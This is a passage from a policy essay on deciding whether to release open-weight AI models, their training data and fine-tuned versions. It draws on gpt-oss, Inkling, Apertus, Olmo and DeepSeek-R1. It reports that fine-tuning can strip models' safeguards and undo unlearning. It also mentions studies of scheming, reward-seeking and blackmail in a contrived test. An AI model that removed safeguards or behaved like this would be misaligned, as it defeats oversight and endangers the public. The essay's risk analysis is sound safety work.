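That second verdict rested on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The last assumption now looks weak. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. A finding of low marginal risk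 therefore holds only for a limited time. The sixth step is useful because later readers can see from it which changes should lead them to reassess the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six had not established an increase in risk, but that did not show the risks were small. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Thin evidence favours release if a developer may publish until somebody demonstrates added harm, but it favours waiting if the developer must first show that the harm is small.

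Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the procedure. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed.

### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and its size depends heavily on which baseline is used. Suppose people attempt some harm 1,000 times a year, and 0.2% of attempts succeed when there are no open models. Five developers then release models one after another, and each release raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points.

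| Open releases so far | Success rate | Successes a year | Added by the latest release | Added by all releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.4% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The fifth developer can truthfully report that its model adds two successes a year, a 20% increase over the current number. Once the model is released, though, there are ten more successes a year than there would be with no open models, a sixfold increase. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is right for judging what this release would change, and the larger one for judging whether the practice of releasing such models has become too dangerous.

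The example holds the number of attempts constant, which favors release. If easier tools also drew in more people, so that attempts rose to 1,500, there would be 18 successes instead of 12. Whether either number is tolerable depends on the type of harm, since society absorbs far more successful frauds than that every day but could not absorb one engineered pandemic.

Closed models are another possible baseline, on the reasoning that an open model adds nothing if a closed one can already do the same. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards fail too. But an open model can pose more risk than a closed one of equal ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as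 closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who switches to the open model also escapes the closed developer's monitoring, which a comparison of test scores does not measure.

Evaluators also need to specify the attacker. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposed describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time. A model may help a lone beginner greatly and a state laboratory hardly at all, so two evaluators who assume different attackers can reach opposite conclusions about it.

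### Testing the model that others could make

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so a developer can at best make this laborious. Outsiders have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

Refusal rates, which developers often report, are therefore a poor measure of an open model's danger. Some models rarely refuse to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Where safeguards do work, they can hide more danger in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to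 405 billion parameters, with and without safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability widened as the models grew.

An ordinary test shows only the lower limit of what a model can do. To estimate the upper limit, the developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test before release, in which it trains the model to do harmful tasks.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build an equivalent one from scratch.

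The team used the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They made one version that almost never refused, and then trained the model further in two fields. For biology, they gave it specialist material and practice searching the web. For cybersecurity, they used 264 exercises from hacking competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They published none of the altered models.

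OpenAI compared gpt-oss with two kinds of baseline. The first was its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A score below o3's therefore suggested that gpt-oss was below that level too. The second baseline was a set of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which OpenAI used to assess marginal risk.

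In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for that. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web search.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. Scores on professional-level exercises, which the team had kept out of the training, rose slightly but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

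The team also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises at least once if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker searching a copy of public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available. This conclusion depends more on the comparison with o3 than on the comparison with other open models. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model they measured on the biology tests, so a rule against adding any risk might have blocked its release. However, they had not given the other open models the same harmful training, which probably exaggerated its lead.

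Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent software was simple. The team did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, though a determined attacker might try to.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations fulfilled. The exception was a request for clear criteria for when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check how the altered model scored, but not what score would have stopped the release.

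METR's assignment was also narrow. OpenAI limited METR's suggestions to changes it could make in 14 business days, did not ask METR whether to publish the weights, and had the right to approve METR's text. The review excluded actors richer than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that heavily retrains the model for honest reasons and then publishes the result. The original developer cannot control whether this happens, and an attacker could download the improved model.

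The findings also became outdated quickly. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 could get about a third of the way through AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task AISI expects to take a human expert 20 hours. The test differed from OpenAI's, but the result suggests that although open models could not carry out attacks on their own in 2025, this can no longer be assumed.

### The assessment of Inkling

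Thinking Machines faced an easier question with Inkling and Inkling-Small because neither was among the most capable models. It asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company thought a model could add such risk even if it was no more capable in dangerous fields, because one that handles images and sound, or is unusually easy to customise or run, could make an existing danger more accessible.

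The internal tests covered three areas. The first was whether the models had dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking and could use it in realistic settings. The second was how they responded to direct requests for harmful content or actions. For the third, the company paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, and presented them in 17 languages as text, images or audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would appear perfectly safe. In all three areas, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

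Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, including ones about self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the model could do. It concluded from these tests that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

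This was broader than the gpt-oss study, which covered only biology and cybersecurity. But its conclusion is almost entirely about marginal risk. Being "in line with other open-weight models" is reassuring only if those models are acceptable, and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro give some reason to doubt that they will stay acceptable.

Few developers do even this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices, designed mostly for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open ones. The paper proposes criteria for evaluations proportional to those risks and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the criteria labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The public therefore has no good estimate of what a determined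 user could do with most open models. This gap also weakens every marginal comparison that uses those models as a baseline.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues offer a way to get from such evidence to a decision. Their framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

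- **Deployment environment** is where and under what oversight people will run the model. For open weights, that could be anywhere.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like a developer's own. The groups interact, since a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else.
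- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without safeguards, including whatever a well-resourced actor could draw out by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and the developer can release it in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing in stages (as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3), limiting downloads to approved users, or offering the model through an API for now. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

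Tse and colleagues' most important argument is that open-weight models should have lower capability thresholds than closed ones. A closed developer can tolerate a fairly dangerous ability because it can turn away suspicious customers and monitor the rest. Once weights are published, every kind of attacker can use them in any setting, and the safeguards may not survive. They concede that the contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice, since customers have also overridden safeguards through closed developers' fine-tuning services. They add that thresholds for open models could rise again if the community that uses them gets good at finding threats.

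The argument for lower thresholds is sound, but nobody can yet say how much lower they should be. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues also measure the resilience dimension for the society that receives the model. Published weights reach every society, including those with old hospital computers and no checks on DNA orders, so a cautious developer would have to consider the societies least able to cope.

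Lower thresholds are also hard to reconcile with another of their recommendations, that releases exceeding the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation and those well below them get lighter checks. This saves effort on models that add little. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model "well below" them in 2027 may be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. The lighter checks are safe only if a fixed limit on capability also applies.

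### Rising risk and the value of one refusal

This objection applies to marginal tests in general, because risk can climb steadily even when every release passes. In the example of the five developers, each could defend its two extra successes, but together they would multiply the harm by six. Wallace and colleagues raise the problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk, the total level of danger, along with marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases means the threshold should change.

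Developers can reasonably reply that refusing one release changes little when equally capable models are already public. Attackers will use those instead, and the developer will give up the benefits of release without preventing much harm. Comparable open models tend to arrive close together. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in its timeline of important releases, in June, July and August 2026 respectively.

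The reply is correct about models that merely equal what is public, but those models don't raise the risk, because they don't add 0.2 points to anyone's success rate. A model that does add 0.2 points has, by definition, no public equal, so refusing to release it prevents two successes a year until an equal is published. If a rival publishes one three months later, the refusal will have prevented half a success. Even that small number may matter a great deal for a harm on the scale of a pandemic, and defenders can use the three months.

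By the same reasoning, the benefits of a release are smaller where an equally good open model already exists, because most of the start-ups, hospitals and researchers in the signers' argument can use that one. Another release adds a second supplier, and perhaps better support for some language or easier terms. A developer that counts only the marginal harm but all the benefits of openness is measuring them against different baselines.

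A defensible decision therefore starts by comparing the worst-case version of the model with an absolute limit on risk. If that version could substantially help someone cause mass casualties and nothing comparable is public, the case for withholding the weights is strong even if the benefits are large, partly because the developer can still release them later. If that version is well under the limit, some added risk is acceptable, and the decision should depend on whether the added benefits outweigh it.

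The hardest case is a model that is over the limit when comparable models are already public. Withholding it directly protects few people. But if every developer releases its model for that reason, one company's release of a more dangerous model is enough for the others to feel justified in releasing theirs. No single developer can solve this by improving its own tests. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models before release would address the problem, though he accepts that the testing would have to include China to be effective. A shared test would also need a shared pass mark, and Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

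## Should the training data and the recipe be released too?

Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the recipe, but a few publish almost everything. They include the Swiss institutions that make the Apertus models, the American non-profit Ai2 (Allen Institute for AI), which makes the OLMo models, and the developers of Instella-MoE. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures and training code.

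Training data and recipes carry different risks from weights. They give little help to someone who wants to misuse a model right away, because training takes money, skill and time. They mainly help researchers, who can find out why a model behaves as it does, and other developers, who can build the same abilities into their own models.

### What outsiders can do with the data

With the data, the code and enough computing power, outsiders can train the model again and check whether the developer's account is accurate, though hardly anyone will do this for a large model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. That figure excludes the experiments that led to the recipe.

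Partial reproduction is more practical. A researcher can load a checkpoint, change one ingredient and continue training to see the effect. A fair comparison also requires knowing the order in which the model saw the data, which can't be determined from the corpus alone. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of models that another group trained on Ai2's corpus, includes 386 saved training states and the data order, so anyone can regenerate the data used at any training step.

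The training data also shows whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. Outsiders who have only the weights can look for signs of memorisation, such as the model completing a test question from its first few words, but these signs are easy to miss. With the data, they can search for the questions directly.

Ettinger and colleagues argue that hidden data has already confused research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the right answers. Researchers mostly ran these experiments on open-weight models with undisclosed training data. In some, rewards unrelated to the right answer raised scores as much as real rewards did, which can happen when the test questions were already in the model's training data. Such contamination can also distort release decisions, because a developer comparing its model with existing ones may partly be measuring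 how much each has memorised.

For safety, the most important use of released training data is tracing a behaviour to its source. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire had done this with Olmo 3. Ai2 had trained the model on pairs of responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. This improved the model in general but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It could then change those examples and measure the effect.

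Goodfire also found that the training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to test for this, so tests on the finished weights would almost certainly have missed it. Such tests could have revealed the problem with harmful requests, but not its cause.

Tracing is cruder for pretraining data, which is far larger. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, estimated how strongly individual documents influenced the smaller Olmo 3 model's answers. The scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl grouped the documents into 576 combinations of topic and format. Social and scientific reasoning depended on different parts of the corpus. Making the model unlearn influential topics, such as literature, harmed its social reasoning more than making it unlearn randomly chosen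 material. Riedl calls this partial evidence that the link is causal.

Even complete training data does not guarantee that outsiders can tell why a model behaves as it does. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour. For two behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. The behaviour had largely come from the model that wrote the original answers, and the researchers could not identify which features of the text transmitted it.

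In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a similar puzzle with Apertus 1.5. The models sometimes claim that another company made them, although the team found no such claim in its post-training data. Developers who publish text written by a model should therefore also name that model, since the name may explain more about such behavior than the text does.

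### LAION-5B: a fault that outsiders found

The best-known discovery of illegal material in training data involved LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B dataset that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. His methods included comparing digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the entries. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, using lists of links and fingerprints from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada.

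The original publication of the list did harm. Anyone who had downloaded the images on it probably had illegal material on their disks, and LAION could not recall the copies of the list or the models that people had trained with it. But Thiel could find the problem because LAION had published the list. A company that gathered images from the web in private could easily have collected the same material, and no outsider would have been able to look for it.

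The case supports checking data before publication more than it supports keeping data secret. The fingerprint databases existed before 2022, and LAION's later work with the organisations that hold them showed that such a check was possible. Outsiders still need to examine the data after publication, because a fingerprint can only identify an image that someone has already reported.

### Reasons to keep data back

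Copyright is the most common obstacle. A developer that publishes its training data distributes other people's books, articles and pictures. Publishing a list of links instead avoids this, but copyright owners can still see whether the developer used their work, and a company facing lawsuits may not want to reveal that.

Releasing a training corpus can also make personal information easier to find and harder to delete. A person's address, old forum posts and medical history may all be public on separate websites, but a corpus can bring them together in one searchable file. If someone takes down a page, the developer can leave it out of the next training run, as the Apertus team does when a site owner opts out, but it cannot remove the page from copies of the corpus that others have already downloaded.

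Some training data is dangerous in itself, such as detailed descriptions of how to grow a pathogen. Releasing an ordinary web corpus probably adds little risk, because attackers can already find the same pages with a search engine. A specialist collection, such as the biology material OpenAI gathered for its worst-case test of gpt-oss, adds more because it would save an attacker the work of deciding what is worth reading.

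The hardest objection to answer is the loss of commercial advantage, because the same disclosures that hurt the developer help everyone else. Choosing data takes many experiments. To test a possible text source, the Apertus team trained a small model for 40,000 steps, then for another 10,000 with the new source making up 30% of the data, and kept the source only if the results improved. Xu and colleagues published the results, so rivals need not repeat the work. A university can consider that a success, but a company that depends on selling access to its models may not. Xu and colleagues also concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, so companies have seen little evidence that complete openness pays.

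### Degrees of disclosure

A developer can publish part of its data, or information about it, and still allow some of these uses.

| What the developer publishes | Reproduce the model | Find test questions | Trace a behaviour | Find illegal or private material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Yes, with the recipe and enough computing power | Yes | Often | Yes |
| List of sources with processing code | Roughly, if the sources still exist | Mostly, after rebuilding the corpus | Mostly, after rebuilding the corpus | Only what is still available |
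| Fine-tuning data only | Only the later stages, starting from a published base model | Only in that data | Only behaviours learned in those stages | Only in that data |
| Written summary | No | No | No, but it may suggest where to look | No, but it may raise suspicions about a source |

A list of sources becomes less useful as websites change or disappear, which makes it harder for researchers to rebuild the corpus but helps people who have deleted something about themselves. Fixed versions of each dataset let researchers rebuild the corpus, but they also keep personal information that people have since deleted. A developer may therefore reasonably provide fixed versions of code and mathematics collections but only links to personal web pages.

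Releasing the fine-tuning data is often the best compromise. It is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and developers write or generate much of it themselves, so fewer outsiders have rights in it. It was also the part Goodfire needed to explain why Olmo had become more compliant. Researchers can't use it to explain what a model learned in pretraining, though, and a company may regard it as its most valuable data.

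A written summary of the training data, which European Union law requires of many developers, allows none of the four uses by itself. It also depends on the developer knowing what data it used, and the developer may not know. Xu and colleagues had to discard the first training run of their smaller model, partly because its text mixture had left out the best English web text, mathematics and code. Nobody had noticed the omission, so a summary based on the team's plans would have been wrong. The files were spread across team members' personal directories, and there was no single list of them.

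### Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the development of Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026. It comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions and accepts text, images and sound. The team published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training and evaluation code, and the charter of principles that guided the models' alignment. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models.

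The Apertus team describes all its training data as open, but it did not put everything into one download. A public spreadsheet lists each dataset with its version and licence, and outsiders get third-party data from the original providers. The team also released its processing code for the pretraining data. Disclosure is nearly complete for fine-tuning, where the team published the mixture as a single dataset, with each part under its own licence, and also released the preference pairs it built. Outsiders can rebuild most of the corpus, but only while the providers keep the right versions online.

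The rules for third-party data were strict in some ways. The team excluded material whose licence allowed only non-commercial or research use, or required people to share adapted versions on the same terms. It also followed the machine-readable files that site owners use to keep crawlers away. If an owner opted out this year, the team also dropped copies of the page from earlier years.

These rules were harder to apply to images. For one large dataset, MINT-1T, the team had no record of the site owners' preferences for about 96% of the data. It considered discarding all of those pages, but instead dropped only pages from domains known to have opted out, which removed about 2% of the data. The team noted that it could not check for an opt-out when a dataset gave only the address of the company hosting an image.

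Many image datasets were lists of links, as LAION-5B had been. When the team began downloading the images, some requests went to blacklisted addresses and set off the supercomputing centre's security monitoring. Internet providers eventually blocked an address that other scientists at the centre also used. The team then built a filter that rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads. Xu and colleagues say this filter protects the network and is not a thorough scan for sexual or violent content. For images and sound, they otherwise relied on the original publishers' filtering. Given LAION-5B's history, the filtering of images and sound is the weakest part of the release, although outsiders can use the published list of sources to check the data themselves.

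Xu and colleagues say that openness lets users fine-tune away the safety behaviour of the Apertus 1.5 models and misuse them at scale. Both risks come from the weights. The developers' defences include safety training, the acceptable-use policy and tests by outside organisations before release, some of them on versions with the refusals removed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability. That is a fair defence of Apertus 1.5, but it would not apply to a much stronger model.

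### Ai2's checkpoints

Ai2 released the newest members of the OLMo family on 30 November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and evaluation results. The release also includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most saved every 1,000 training steps.

Apertus is meant for public administrations and businesses as well as researchers, whereas Olmicro is mainly for people who want to study how models learn. Olmicro's models are small enough that others can realistically reproduce them in full. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, and training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Findings from the small models can carry over to larger ones. A trend line based on the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points,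 though even that model is tiny compared with the ones companies sell.

Checkpoints let researchers, including those outside AI laboratories, find out when a behaviour appeared during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to detect whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue whatever earns its reward rather than the intended task. The method compares checkpoints from different points in training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied this method during a training course, using Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person's negative result on one model is weak evidence, but the test would have been impossible with only the final weights.

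Releasing earlier checkpoints of a powerful model adds a risk beyond that of the final weights. A checkpoint saved before safety training will refuse less than the finished model, but this adds little risk if users can remove the refusals anyway. A checkpoint saved before the developer removed a dangerous ability is more worrying, because it still has that ability and the final weights may not. The developer should test such checkpoints separately or leave them out of the release.

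### DeepSeek-R1: a method without its data

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a paper explaining how it trained the model. It did not publish the training data or the detailed settings.

The central experiment was a version called R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek trained it from its base model, V3, without example answers to imitate. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

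The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and each right answer earns 1 point. The average score is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, 0.43, and gets about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. It adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

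If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from this reward. The problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which is one reason the missing data mattered.

According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning to produce R1, which scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also used 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning, to train smaller models.

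Other groups began trying to reproduce these results almost immediately. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares their work. Each project below fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. LIMO shows how little data can be enough to partly match DeepSeek's small models, though it did not set out to copy them.

| Project | Fine-tuning examples | Score on AIME 2024 | Data published? |
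|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% | No |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | Yes |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% | Yes |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | Yes |

AM and Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's small model without its training data. But they used R1 to write the reasoning in their examples, which they could do because DeepSeek had made R1 available. They therefore copied an existing ability and did not show that they could have produced it independently.

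Attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning tested the recipe more directly but achieved less. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the best open reproduction with about 7 billion parameters had reached 43.3% on the AIME by April 2025. That score is respectable for a model with roughly a hundredth of V3's parameters, but it doesn't show that the published recipe was enough to recreate R1. Another project, TinyZero, reproduced R1-Zero's sudden moments of self-correction with about 300 lines of core code and very little hardware.

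Some of the success was also due to the base models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that most of these attempts used Qwen2.5, whose base models could already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers. A recipe may therefore appear to have created an ability that the base model already had.

The Light-R1 team found questions from MATH500, a common mathematics test, in several of the other replications' datasets. The team could check because those projects had published their data, but nobody outside DeepSeek could run the same check on R1. Zhang and colleagues report that only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described proper checks for overlap with test questions.

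### When a recipe spreads further than weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its capabilities immediately, including people who could never train a model. Fewer people can use a training recipe, but it can improve many models besides the one it was made for. A recipe is likely to spread a capability further when it works on different base models, costs little compared with pretraining, and contains something other developers didn't already know.

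R1's method largely met these conditions. Zeng and colleagues tried R1-Zero's kind of training on ten base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and described design choices that made it work. The models behaved differently from one another during training, so the recipe needed adjustment. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both had a stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, long after stronger models had overtaken R1. Other companies were also working on such methods and might have published something similar within months, so DeepSeek's paper probably sped up the spread of these methods more than it caused it.

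The weights and the recipe were also more useful together, because other developers learned from the recipe what to try and used R1 to generate the kind of examples that DeepSeek had not released. A company that publishes a reasoning model's weights but keeps its recipe secret should therefore expect others to copy part of the result, though perhaps not to improve on it.

When a training recipe produces a dangerous capability, the specialised parts, such as a training environment that rewards working attacks, matter more than the general algorithm, which rarely needs to be withheld. A general algorithm such as GRPO also works for algebra, translation and bug fixing, and researchers benefit from knowing how it works. A developer can estimate what the specialised parts would contribute by using them to train an older, weaker public model and measuring how much its dangerous abilities improve.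 If they improve a great deal, the developer should withhold the specialised parts even if it publishes its own model's weights.

### The list of what a developer removed

Some developers filter hazardous material out of their pretraining data, as OpenAI did with biology for gpt-oss. A fully open release would include the filter and a record of what it removed, so that outsiders could check whether it had also removed harmless material, such as ordinary medical research. But an attacker could use that record as a reading list, or fine-tune a model on the documents it lists, even if all of them are already on the web.

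The more precisely a filter picks out dangerous documents, the stronger the case for not publishing the list of documents it removed. A crude filter that removes every page containing the word "virus" produces a list with millions of harmless entries, which helps nobody find the dangerous ones. When experts help build a precise filter, most of the documents on the list are dangerous.

The Apertus team withheld the criteria it used in its safety tests to judge how useful the models could be for weapons and child abuse, because those criteria could help malicious users. But it offers the review report on request.

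A list of the documents removed from the training data is hard to keep secret when the rest of the data pipeline is public. If a developer publishes both its unfiltered data and its final corpus, anyone can compare the two to find what was removed. Publishing the filter has much the same effect, since people can run it on the same web pages. Replacing the documents with digital fingerprints, as child protection organisations do with images, doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can calculate fingerprints for a whole public web crawl and look for matches.

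LAION's case suggests a partial remedy. Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion entries, some 300 million fewer than the original, so the 2,236 removed links are hard to distinguish from the other missing entries. A developer could remove many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. It could also publish the filter's purpose and error rates and let a few vetted reviewers inspect the list itself. Outsiders would then have to trust those reviewers, which seems reasonable for this small part of the data.

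## Which fine-tuned versions should be released?

By the end of training, a developer usually has several sets of weights it could publish: the base model, one or more assistants made from it, and sometimes specialist or experimental versions. Outsiders will make many more from what it publishes, so the developer also has to consider which versions will exist regardless of its decision. Publishing a version adds little risk if outsiders could make it themselves in an afternoon, but may add a great deal if they could not make it at all.

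### The base model and the assistant

Developers usually publish the post-trained assistant, which almost anyone can use. The base model serves a smaller group, mainly researchers who want to see what pretraining alone produced and companies that want to build an assistant with their own rules and tone. The base model has no safety training, so it looks riskier than the assistant.

But once the assistant is public, withholding the base model protects very little. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Anyone who downloads the assistant therefore gets nearly all of the base model's knowledge, and can train the assistant to stop refusing requests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most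 popular open-weight language models and were able to tamper with every one despite its safeguards.

As with other early checkpoints, developers have a better reason to withhold the base model if they removed dangerous knowledge after pretraining. Even then, withholding it may give little protection. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best of them. The other reason to withhold a base model is commercial, because it is a good starting point for a rival's product.

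Releasing only the base model withholds more capability, because post-training improves a model's abilities as well as its behavior, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning showed. Someone who wanted a strong reasoning model would have to do that training themselves. But honest users would get a model that isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and would have to add refusals themselves. If a model is dangerous mainly because it reasons well, releasing only the base model may be a workable compromise, but only until someone applies a published training recipe to it.

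### Specialists in medicine and security

A medical fine-tune helps clinics that could not train their own, and a security fine-tune helps people who defend networks. Either may refuse fewer requests than the general assistant. The maker of a security model has to train it to write attacks because testers need them, while a medical model may lose some refusals by accident during fine-tuning.

The risk that a specialist model adds depends on which training materials its developer has that others lack. If a company trains a model on public medical textbooks, anyone with the same books and the public assistant can do the same, so publishing the result mostly saves them time. If it trains the model on 100,000 private consultations, nobody else can repeat the work. Releasing that model has a much larger benefit, but also a much larger danger of revealing something about a patient.

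Fine-tuned security models also differ in how much they would help attackers. OpenAI's cybersecurity training of gpt-oss barely improved the model at cybersecurity tasks, so publishing that version would have given attackers little. A model trained on a security firm's private records of successful break-ins could help them far more. It would give them expertise that took years to collect, without their needing the records or the people who understood them.

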